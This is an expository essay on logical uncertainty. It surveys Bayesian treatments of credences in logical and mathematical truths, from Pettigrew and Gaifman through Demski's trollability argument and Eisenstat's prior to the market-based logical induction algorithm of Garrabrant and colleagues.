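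Pettigrew's main example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". A student who has not looked closely at C has eight personal possibilities, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. Any three credences are then permissible, even a lower credence in C than in A. Once she notices what C means, only four possibilities remain. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If she then works out that A and B can't both be true, three possibilities remain, and her credence in C must equal that sum.

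The arguments for conditionalization also imply how the reasoner should update. She gives the possibilities weights that match her credences, sets the weight of any possibility she rules out to zero, and rescales the rest. In the table, she starts with credences of 0.25 in A, 0.67 in B and 0.75 in "A or B", then learns that A and B can't both be true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on both A and B | 2/12 | 0 |
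| Weight on A only | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Weight on B only | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Weight on neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |
| Credence in A | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Credence in B | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Credence in "A or B" | 0.75 | 0.70 |

This is ordinary conditionalization except that she needs no earlier credence in what she learns. Garber's treatment of Einstein required one, because X had to be a proposition Einstein already had an opinion about.

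Pettigrew's rule sometimes permits more than one answer. Suppose the student had the same three credences before she noticed what C means. Many weightings of the eight possibilities fit those credences. On one of them, noticing what C means leaves her credences unchanged. On another, which treats the three sentences as independent, they rise to 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90.

Dogramaci objects that a similar theory, proposed by Robbie Williams, requires nothing of anyone, since for any proposition there might be someone who has not ruled it out. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that there is no proposition everybody must be certain of. A particular person may still have to be certain of a particular proposition. For example, Pettigrew has taught logic many times and has proved, in several systems, that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If some lapse left Pettigrew with a credence of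 0.5 in this, that credence would be irrational according to the theory. The reply works as long as we can tell what someone has ruled out without looking at her credences. Pettigrew leaves the question of what someone has ruled out to a separate account of how people learn, so the theory is hard to apply to someone who once followed a proof and now feels unsure.

Dogramaci also builds on Hacking, but focuses on norms for changing credences over time. On this view, a person doesn't have to be certain of every logical truth, but she should revise her credences when a proof gives her knowledge of one. However, a proof can be doubtful too. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, contained an error.

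Personal possibilities have to include impossible worlds, in which some logical or mathematical falsehood is true. Some philosophers treat these worlds as sets of sentences, and at least one treats them as concrete places. Pettigrew needs only that every sentence the person has a credence in is either true or false in each world. A harder question is which impossible worlds a competent reasoner may take seriously. Excluding every world that contains an elementary mistake would exclude even those where the rules of arithmetic are true and the distant digit of π is 3. A long chain of simple steps leads from those rules to 7, so in any such world at least one step must have true premises and a false conclusion. The reasoner can take these worlds seriously only because she doesn't know where the mistake is.

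### How much logic should she work out?

If ignorance is permissible, a person could apparently avoid criticism by never thinking. *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, 2020) raises the related objection that Hacking's theory doesn't capture what ordinary people can and can't infer with limited cognitive resources. The student who hasn't noticed that C means "A or B" could easily do so, whereas nobody could easily find the distant digit of π.

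Hacking and Pettigrew answer with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. A person who will soon face a decision, and who plans to conditionalize, never expects to do worse by first receiving free information. If the information might change her decision, she expects to do better. Reasoning takes time and effort, but she should still do it when the expected gain is worth more to her than that time and effort. Suppose she will win $1 for correctly naming a particular digit of π. If she assigns probability 0.1 to each possible value, a guess is worth $0.10 to her, and knowing the answer would be worth $1. She should compute the digit if the time and effort are worth less than $0.90 to her, which may well be true for the hundredth digit but is not for the 10³⁰th.

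Good called credences like these "dynamic" probabilities, meaning that they can change through calculation alone, without new observations. In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of her chances changes as she analyses further ahead.

The answer based on the time and effort that reasoning takes fits many ordinary judgements. Someone who knows some logic has little excuse for doubting that "neither A nor B" implies "not A". A first-year student may reasonably be unsure of a law that her teacher has derived a hundred times, because deriving it would take her more effort. Pettigrew also gets a version of Smithies's view from this answer. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would be irrational not to know every logical truth. It might still rationally not know every fact about the world,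 because gathering evidence would take effort.

Skipper and Bjerring want a model of the reasoning itself, which this answer doesn't provide. Pettigrew treats the projects as complementary, with theirs explaining how someone arrives at a logical truth and Pettigrew's explaining what to do with it. Whether more reasoning is worthwhile can also depend on which weighting the student uses, and Pettigrew says the student has to do it only if it is worthwhile under every weighting that fits her credences. Estimating the gain also takes some reasoning. If she had to justify that reasoning in the same way, she would never get started, so at some point she has to rely on habit or a rough guess.

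### Coherence within a limited set of sentences

Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, instead restricts the sentences a reasoner considers to a finite set. For her, one sentence follows from others only if there is a derivation in which every line belongs to the set. Her possibilities are the ways of making the sentences true or false that respect these derivations, and her credences must be coherent over those possibilities.

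Suppose a reasoner wonders whether 8,051 is prime. Her set of sentences contains "8,051 is prime", "8,051 is divisible by 83", and the obvious "if 8,051 is divisible by 83, then it is not prime". She accepts the third sentence, which leaves three possible combinations of truth values for the first two.

| Possibility | Credence with the small set | Credence with the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Prime, not divisible by 83 | 0.40 | 0 |
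| Not prime, divisible by 83 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Not prime, not divisible by 83 | 0.59 | 0 |

The credences in the middle column are coherent relative to the small set. Credences of 0.40 in "prime" and 0.70 in "divisible by 83" would not have been, because the two can't both be true and the credences add up to more than 1. She then adds four sentences to the set: 83 × 100 = 8,300, 83 × 3 = 249, 8,300 − 249 = 8,051, and therefore 83 × 97 = 8,051. The set now contains the derivation, so coherence requires the credences in the last column.

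This is more realistic than Garber's requirement that a reasoner be certain of every truth of propositional logic, however long, because Gaifman's reasoner has to respect only derivations written in sentences she is considering. She gets to the last column by enlarging the range of things she has opinions about, like the food inspector who thought of contaminated strips. She doesn't get there by conditionalizing within the small set, since it contained no sentence about 83 × 97.

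The theory needs a way to choose the set. If a person may choose it freely, she can protect a careless opinion by leaving out the sentence that would refute it. If the set has to contain every short sentence of arithmetic, it will contain proofs that she could never find. Gaifman accepts that a person may reasonably have different credences in the same sentence depending on which other sentences she considers with it. That seems right for someone who turns from a quick estimate to a careful calculation. It is less attractive if she has to bet and can get either of two prices by choosing what to think about. Pettigrew's comparison of benefits and drawbacks could help here, because it gives her a reason to enlarge the set when the stakes are high.

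### Divided minds

People often fail to combine things they already know. Fleisher, whose account of Mercury relied on separate belief states for separate tasks, describes several cases that make such states plausible. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that different compartments of his mind guided him on different occasions. In another case, Julie knows that her square room is nine feet on each side, that the area of a square is the side multiplied by itself, and that 9 × 9 = 81, but at the shop she doesn't know how much carpet to buy.

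Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a person by a family of credence functions, one for each condition under which she might have to use her information. For example, someone may be stumped when asked for a country whose name contains three u's but agree at once that "Uruguay" has three. A single credence in "Uruguay has three u's" would fit only one of these responses, but two credence functions can fit both.

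Fragments alone don't solve the problem of π. If each of a person's fragments obeys all the axioms, every fragment is certain of the right digit, and none has the credence of 0.1 that seemed sensible. Unlike the information Julie needs, the 10³⁰th digit isn't anywhere in anyone's mind. Elga and Rayo deal with this by requiring each credence function to respect only the logical facts that are obvious in its condition. As a person's attention moves between questions, further facts become obvious, and she can use expected utility to decide what to think about next. This brings their theory close to Gaifman's, with a person's attention in place of his set of sentences. They also have to say which logical facts are obvious.

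### Being less incoherent

Julia Staffel, in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), keeps full coherence as the ideal and explains why reasoners benefit from getting closer to it, even if they never reach it. Staffel measures incoherence by the distance from a person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. If a person has credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in a proposition and its negation, the nearest coherent credences, by squared distance, are 0.725 and 0.275. If the person moves only halfway, to 0.7375 and 0.2875, the sure loss on a pair of $100 tickets falls from $5 to $2.50. The total Brier score also improves slightly, from 0.1525 to 0.1516 if the proposition is true and from 1.0525 to 1.0516 if it is false.

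This improves on a standard that only classifies everyone as incoherent, and it works well when a person can find out which way to move her credences. She can't do that with the digit of π. If the digit is 7, the only coherent credences are 1 for 7 and 0 for the rest, and the person with 0.1 on each value is at a squared distance of 0.9 from them. Someone who splits her credence evenly between 3 and 7 on a whim is at a squared distance of only 0.5. She is less incoherent by this measure, but she has no better reason for her credences than if she had picked 3 and 8, which would have put her at 1.5.

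## Can a reasoner treat proofs as evidence and conditionalize on them?

Staffel's measure can't show someone betting on a digit of π which way to move her credences, but a proof that the digit is 7 would. A natural Bayesian proposal is therefore to give her a prior over every sentence of mathematics and have her conditionalize on each theorem when someone proves it. Garber treated Einstein as conditionalizing on one new logical fact, and this proposal extends that treatment to all of arithmetic.

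Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute some sentences. One can consistently extend the axioms in many ways until they settle every sentence. A reasoner could spread her probability over these complete consistent extensions. Her credence in a sentence would be the total probability of the extensions that contain it.

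These credences would be coherent, but every extension contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, so she would be certain of all the theorems from the start and could learn nothing from proofs. To learn from proofs, she has to start with possibilities that obey fewer logical rules. One option is to allow every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys propositional logic. Some of these labellings make "The 10³⁰th digit of π is 3" true along with all the axioms of arithmetic, whatever the digit really is. Each theorem she learns rules out the labellings on which it is false. If she could learn them all, only the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic would remain.

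### Random theories

The proposal still needs a prior. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, defines one by building a theory at random. A process draws sentences one after another, choosing each symbol at random, so short sentences are more likely than long ones. It skips any sentence that contradicts those it has already kept, and it never stops. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it.

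This prior is fully coherent. A logical truth never contradicts anything consistent, so the process never skips it and will eventually draw it. If A entails B and the process has drawn A, it can never draw anything that rules out B, so it will eventually draw B too.

No program can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski instead describes a program that estimates the probability of A by building many random theories, extending each until it contains A or its negation. The program checks for contradictions as it builds, and searches longer with each new theory. The proportion of theories that contain A approaches A's true probability, but there is no general way to tell how close the estimate is.

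The program's estimates are of some interest even before it settles a question. Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, and no one refuted this for more than two centuries. A program that hadn't had time to find the refutation would judge Mersenne's claim, like any other open question, by the connections it had found so far.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version of the prior that draws computer programs that print sentences, instead of drawing the sentences directly. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that this version doesn't predict ordinary data as well as Solomonoff's prior does.

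### Learning generalizations

Demski admits that the 2012 prior has another weakness. A reasoner's credence in a generalization need not approach 1, however many instances she sees. The random process might draw "some number lacks this property" early on. That sentence doesn't contradict "0 has it", "1 has it" and so on, however long the list, because first-order logic allows for an exception that no numeral names.

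*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem by adding two conditions. The first, due to Gaifman, requires the credence in "everything has the property" to equal the limit of the credences in longer and longer conjunctions of its instances. The second requires a positive prior for every sentence that is true in some model where any exception to a generalization has a name. Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient for learning every generalization that is true in such a model.

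For example, suppose a reasoner's prior credence in a generalization is 0.1. Her prior credence that its first n instances are all true must then fall towards 0.1 as n grows. If that credence is 0.2 for some n, seeing those n instances raises her credence in the generalization to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. If it is 0.11 for a larger n, seeing that many instances raises her credence in the generalization to about 0.91.

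They prove that some prior meets both conditions. Their construction lists all the sentences that have a suitable model, chooses one such model for each, and gives the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list is true in at least one model with positive weight. But nobody can carry out the construction, because no general procedure determines which sentences belong on the list.

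The first condition is also very demanding in arithmetic. Suppose every number has some property that we can check for any given number by calculation. Every instance is then a theorem, so a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms is certain of any finite list of instances. If the language names only the ordinary numbers, the condition requires her to be certain of the generalization too, even if the axioms don't prove it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski that a prior meeting this condition has no computable approximation. So we must choose between a prior that a program can approach, such as Demski's, and one that learns every generalization of this kind.

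### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Even without Gaifman's condition, no program can compute credences that are coherent with Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could calculate such a credence for any sentence to within 0.1. Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "the program's output for S is below 0.5". If the output is below 0.5, Peano arithmetic proves that it is, so S is a theorem and its credence should be 1. If the output is 0.5 or more, Peano arithmetic proves that too, so S is refutable and its credence should be 0. In both cases the output is wrong by at least 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate to within 0.1.

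The same reasoning shows that no program can sort all sentences into two piles, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other.

A computable reasoner therefore has to give something up. She can settle for estimates that improve forever without a known margin of error, as Demski's do, or she can respect only propositional logic, which a program can check with truth tables. With the second option, she treats "every number x equals itself" and "every number y equals itself" as unrelated sentences until someone shows her they are equivalent.

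Paul Christiano proposed another compromise in 2014. According to *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, his algorithm is tractable and relaxes the constraints of logical consistency while aiming to preserve useful inferences and correct updating. It also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this work, like Hacking's, requires a reasoner to be at least as confident of B as of A only once someone has proved that A implies B. They object that this leaves open what the credences should be before the proof. The objection matters in practice because mathematicians often have good reason to suspect an implication long before they can prove it.

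### A manipulator who never lies

If a reasoner adopts a computable prior that respects propositional logic and conditionalizes on each theorem she hears, someone who chooses which theorems to announce can move her credences almost at will. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* presents this argument and calls such a person a troll.

Let φ be an open conjecture to which the reasoner gives credence 0.5, and let ψ be a sentence to which she gives credence 0.5 conditional on φ. The troll announces a theorem, "φ implies ψ". This rules out only the possibility that φ is true and ψ is false.

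| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| φ and not ψ | 0.25 | 0 |
| not φ | 0.50 | 2/3 |

Her credence in φ falls to 1/3. In general, the announcement multiplies the odds of φ by P(ψ | φ), which is 1/2 here. The axiom of choice, for example, implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach-Tarski theorem). Demski notes that someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

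But the troll can keep announcing true theorems. A second theorem of this kind, with a new ψ that again has credence 0.5 given φ, reduces her credence in φ to 1/5. After ten theorems it is about 0.001. The troll can then announce theorems of the form "not-φ implies ψ", each of which halves the odds against φ. Ten of those return her credence to 0.5, and another ten raise it to 0.999.

Demski attributes the proof for this version mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It has four conditions:

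- a program can compute the reasoner's credences
- the credences respect propositional logic
- no theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 0
- her credence in φ is strictly between 0 and 1

The troll needs a theorem ψ with P(ψ | φ) of at most 1/2, and one always exists. If P(ψ | φ) were above 1/2 for every theorem, it would be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, because her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by calculating her credences, but no program can separate them. Since ψ is a theorem, "φ implies ψ" is one too. Her new credences meet the first three conditions again, so the troll can repeat the process as long as her credence in φ has not reached 0 or 1.

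In another version, the reasoner conditionalizes on the fact that a theorem is provable instead of on the theorem itself. This changes which sentences the troll can manipulate, but her credence in some sentences still never settles. The troll can also mislead her badly about a sentence that someone will later prove or refute, right up until they do, so the problem remains even if it hardly matters what anyone believes about sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute.

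The troll doesn't need much computing power either. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) points out that the troll can also use theorems that have less effect on the reasoner's credences. If it can only find theorems that multiply the odds by 0.9, it needs seven of them to match one that halves the odds.

### The evidence is the announcement

Conditionalization was supposed to rule out predictable changes of credence. Before the first announcement, the reasoner's credence in "φ implies ψ" was 0.75. Learning that the implication was true would lower her credence in φ to 1/3, and learning that it was false would raise it to 1. Her expected credence in φ after learning which was the case was 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, the same as her current one. But the troll announces only implications that hold, so the announcements lower her credence in φ and never raise it.

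The troll also knows more than it announces, because it has proved ψ, which is a stronger statement than "φ implies ψ". If she thinks ψ equally likely whether or not φ is true, learning ψ would leave her credence in φ at 0.5. She might notice that the troll has proved ψ if she read the proof, since a proof of ψ need not mention φ. A reasoner who conditionalizes on the implication alone leaves out evidence, like the patient who counts only one of her two test results.

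A similar mistake occurs in the Monty Hall problem, which Hutter and colleagues use as an example. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who must open a different door without revealing the prize, opens door 3. If the contestant conditionalizes only on "the prize is not behind door 3", she will think doors 1 and 2 equally likely. If she also takes the host's rule into account, and assumes that the host chooses at random when both other doors are empty, she will give door 2 probability 2/3 and should switch.

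The same correction works on a simple troll. Suppose the reasoner knows that the troll has a list of ten candidates for ψ and picks one at random from those that φ implies. She gives each candidate credence 0.5 if φ is true, independently of the others. If φ is false, all ten implications hold and the troll has something to announce. If φ is true, the troll has nothing to announce only if all ten candidates are false, which has probability 1/1,024. So hearing one of these implications multiplies the odds of φ by 1,023/1,024 instead of 1/2, and her credence falls only from 0.5 to 0.4998. With a single candidate on the list, the correct answer would have been 1/3 after all.

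So when someone else selects the proofs, under the requirement of total evidence she must conditionalize on the fact that this person announced this theorem at this point. Schoenfield's radio listener had to do the same with news of rain. She therefore needs credences about how the announcer chooses, which are much harder to supply for a real troll than for one with a list of ten. Demski had not found a good way to model this when writing the first post. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* offers little hope of beating a troll simply by expecting one.

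A mathematician working alone has the same problem if she chooses what to prove next. If she looks only for surprising consequences of a conjecture she dislikes, and ignores how she found them, she can lose confidence in the conjecture even if all her proofs are correct. Demski considers this a greater concern than outside manipulators.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists the troll. The prior starts from a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn. As in Demski's prior, a random process draws sentences one after another, but it skips only those that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic. A program can check for such contradictions, so it can compute the credences to any desired accuracy.

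Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner will hear sentences. When someone announces the fifth theorem, the reasoner conditionalizes on "the fifth sentence announced is this one". Her credence in φ is the probability that φ will appear in the sequence.

Suppose μ gives φ and not-φ a probability of 0.01 each. Until the announcements settle φ, it has at least a 1% chance of being the next sentence, so her credence in φ can't fall below 0.01. By the same reasoning, her credence can't rise above 0.99. The troll can still announce "φ implies ψ", and then a later announcement of not-ψ would refute φ. But however many such implications the troll announces, the chance that the next sentence refutes φ is at most 0.99.

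Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever settles. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If the announcements include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, her credences converge to a coherent distribution over its complete extensions.

Demski had worried that a reasoner couldn't resist trolls if she conditionalized on proofs, as she has good reason to plan to do. Eisenstat's reasoner does both, because she conditionalizes on the fact that a theorem was announced as well as on the theorem itself. Her model of the announcer is crude, since she assumes that theorems arrive by random draws from μ. She also expects to hear every sentence settled eventually, although Peano arithmetic can't settle them all. The limits of 0.01 and 0.99 still hold, regardless of what the announcer is really doing.

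These limits offer little protection for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a floor of 0.01 or higher. For a long conjecture whose probability in μ is one in a billion, the guarantee allows the troll to push her credence almost to 0 or 1.

The guarantees also don't ensure that her credences are sensible before the proofs arrive. She might not give credence 0.1 to each value of a distant digit of π, or notice a pattern in the theorems she has already heard. For this reason Eisenstat's prior doesn't replace logical induction, which treats credences as market prices. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) calls logical induction "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

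## How does logical induction set and revise credences in mathematics?

Eisenstat's prior limits how far a troll can move a reasoner's credences, but it gives her little help in setting a credence for an unproved conjecture. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is mainly about such credences. It treats credences as prices in a stock market, and requires only that no fast trading program can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices, and that they have many of the properties one would want from credences in mathematics. But the guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

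### Credences as prices

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 expresses a credence of 0.75. She has to buy and sell shares at her own prices.

A theorem-prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem will appear eventually, but some proofs are so long that the reasoner has to assign credences to many theorems long before they appear.

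Her opponents, the traders, are computer programs. On day n, a trader produces a rule for that day's orders, which can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. It must produce the rule in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. The size of its orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader can't jump from buying a whole share to selling one at $0.50, but it could buy one at $0.49 and sell one at $0.51 if its order shrinks smoothly to zero at some price in between.

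### When a trader exploits the prices

Nobody knows yet what a share in an unproved sentence is worth, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that makes the published theorems true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not". The trader's total gain or loss under one such assignment is a plausible net worth.

Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten shares of B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Its plausible net worth is −$5 if both sentences are false, $5 if exactly one is true, and $15 if both are true. Once "A or B" is proved, the sentences can't both be false, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if nobody can ever prove A or B separately.

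A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's plausible net worth, taken over all days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader's worst plausible net worth is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10, each share is certain to be worth $1, so by day n the trader has made $0.50 × n, which grows without limit.

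A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. This condition is called the logical induction criterion.

### What happens to the Dutch book

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present the logical induction criterion as a weaker version of the Dutch book requirement. They follow Eells in thinking the original requirement is implausibly strong, because a bookie can beat a reasoner by knowing a single logical fact that she doesn't.

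Limiting the bookie's computing time alone would not solve this problem. Someone could write the correct value of the 10³⁰th digit of π into a very short program, which would then buy the right ticket at $0.10 every day. But the program's profit would stop growing once the reasoner had the proof and raised her price to $1. The criterion permits any finite loss, so losing to this program doesn't violate it.

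The criterion is stricter than the usual requirement in one respect, because a trader can exploit the reasoner without a guaranteed profit. A trader that can lose at most $1 exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings are unlimited, even if it may never collect them.

### The algorithm

Each day the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. **List the traders.** It pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and puts the pairs in order. A program that runs out of time makes no trades that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n.
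2. **Cap their budgets.** It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose a copy more than its budget. A copy that has gained money can place larger orders.
3. **Combine them.** It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars.
4. **Set the prices.** It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

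With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets. If some polynomial-time trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it, and that copy's gains would be unlimited. All the other copies together could lose at most $2, so the combined trader would exploit the prices too. Therefore, no polynomial-time trader can exploit prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

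The fourth step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for moving points within a cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at $0 and $1. When the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. The traders' orders have to be continuous for the theorem to apply.

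The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them that the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Those gains add up to less than $1 over any number of days.

An example with two traders shows how this sets a price. Suppose each orders shares in proportion to its money and to the gap between its estimate of a share's value and the price. The first has $1 and estimates the value at $1. The second has $4 and estimates it at $0.50. At a price of $0.60, the first buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4, so their orders cancel and the price stays at $0.60.

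Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction. In both, the parts of the mixture that predict well gain influence. But each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the whole sequence, while a trader can bet only on the pattern it was written for. This is a considerable advantage in mathematics, where someone may notice a regularity without having an opinion about most other questions.

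### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does so for all inputs. Sentence n is "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Running the program on input n proves sentence n, and the proof appears on day n².

Suppose the reasoner ignores the pattern and prices every unproved sentence at $0.50. A trader buys one share of sentence 2 on day 2 and waits for its proof. If the proof arrives on day n, the trader then buys one share of sentence n.

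| Day and sentence | Day the proof appears | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | $1.00 |
| 16 | 256 | $1.50 |
| 256 | 65,536 | $2.00 |

The trader never risks more than its first $0.50, and its profit grows without limit, so these prices violate the criterion. A more general trader buys whenever sentence n costs less than $0.90 on day n, and makes at least $0.10 each time. In a logical inductor, the price can be that low on only finitely many days. The same is true of any other threshold below $1, so the price of sentence n on day n must approach $1, although its proof won't appear until day n².

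In the algorithm, the price rises because money moves from one trader to another. Suppose the first of the two traders above bets on this pattern, and the second treats every unproved sentence as 50% likely. Each new proof moves money from the second to the first. The price of a new sentence is $0.75 when each trader has $2.50, and rises to $0.90 when the first has $4 and the second has $1.

The theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, no matter how long it takes to prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, after verifying enough of Ramanujan's earlier results.

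Traders also push prices to respect logical relations between sentences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so that exactly one of the sentences "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true. If their prices added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each and make $0.20 whichever was true. The sum of the three prices on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, long before anyone knows the output. Hacking's approach doesn't require the three credences to sum to 1 until someone has proved that exactly one of the sentences is true.

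### What happens in the long run

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices converge for any computable theorem-prover that eventually proves everything that follows from a consistent set of axioms, in any order. A troll who controlled the order therefore couldn't keep the prices swinging forever.

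The limiting prices are coherent. The price of every theorem approaches $1, and the price of every refutable sentence approaches $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. No program can compute such credences, as the previous section explained, but a logical inductor approaches them.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. The price cannot fall towards zero, because a trader with $1 could then spend $0.50 on a share when the price fell below $0.50, $0.25 on another when it fell below $0.25, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that nobody could refute, without ever spending more than $1.

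One such sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent. The reasoner never becomes certain of this sentence, even in the limit, but she comes to trust the axioms in practice. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, her credence on day n that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from them approaches 1 as n increases.

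### Digits, calibration and paradox

A logical inductor also gives the answer about π that seemed sensible earlier. Suppose a sequence of digits is so remote that no efficient trader can predict them, in the sense that 7s make up a tenth of the sequence and a tenth of any infinite selection a trader could make from it using the day and the market's prices. Then the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is 7" approaches $0.10 as n grows. Each price moves to $0 or $1 later, when someone computes the digit. The theorem doesn't prove that the digits of π are unpredictable in this way, but if they are, 0.1 is the right credence.

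Calibration needs a similar condition. If the reasoner has a credence of about 0.8 in each of an infinite sequence of sentences, and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the proportion may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π makes a whole cluster true or false. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is reasonable. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, at least 90% are then false. The reasoner looks badly calibrated after each cluster, although she couldn't have done better.

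Sentences about the prices themselves can also have prices. An example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.80". Traders buy this sentence if its price is clearly below $0.80, since it is then true, and sell it if the price is clearly above $0.80, since it is then false. The price approaches $0.80, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

A related theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down. As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the reasoner's expectation of its price on some later day. This resembles the martingale property of a reasoner who conditionalizes, whose credence equals the average of the credences she might have after a test. The version for logical induction holds only approximately and in the long run, but it also covers changes that come from calculation.

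### Revising credences without new evidence

Conditionalization changes a reasoner's credences only when she learns something, but a logical inductor's prices can change on a day when no new theorem appears, because the traders have had more time to calculate and the algorithm has added another trader. This is an improvement for a reasoner with limited computing power, since her opinion of a conjecture should be able to change as she thinks about it.

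When a new theorem appears, she need not adopt her old conditional credences. One can still define those credences in the usual way, by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, but the result must be capped at 1 because her prices on a given day may be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" cost $0.12 and ψ cost $0.01, for example, her conditional credence would be 1,200% without the cap.

The logical induction criterion permits conditionalization but does not require it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning each day's prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic on a sentence ψ yields a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with ψ as an extra axiom. But an inductor whose theorem-prover had output ψ would also satisfy the criterion, and its prices on a particular day might be quite different from the conditioned prices.

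Logical induction does rule out some ways of violating conditionalization. Lewis's bookie made money because he knew in advance how the agent would depart from her conditional credences. An efficient trader could profit in much the same way if it could predict the direction of enough price changes, so a logical inductor can't keep making changes that such a trader can predict forever. It can still change its prices in ways that no efficient trader predicts.

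Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* connects logical induction to Jeffrey's view, radical probabilism. On that view, credences must obey the probability axioms at each time, but they can change in ways other than conditionalizing on observations. Logical induction also relaxes the first requirement, since its prices obey the axioms only approximately on any given day.

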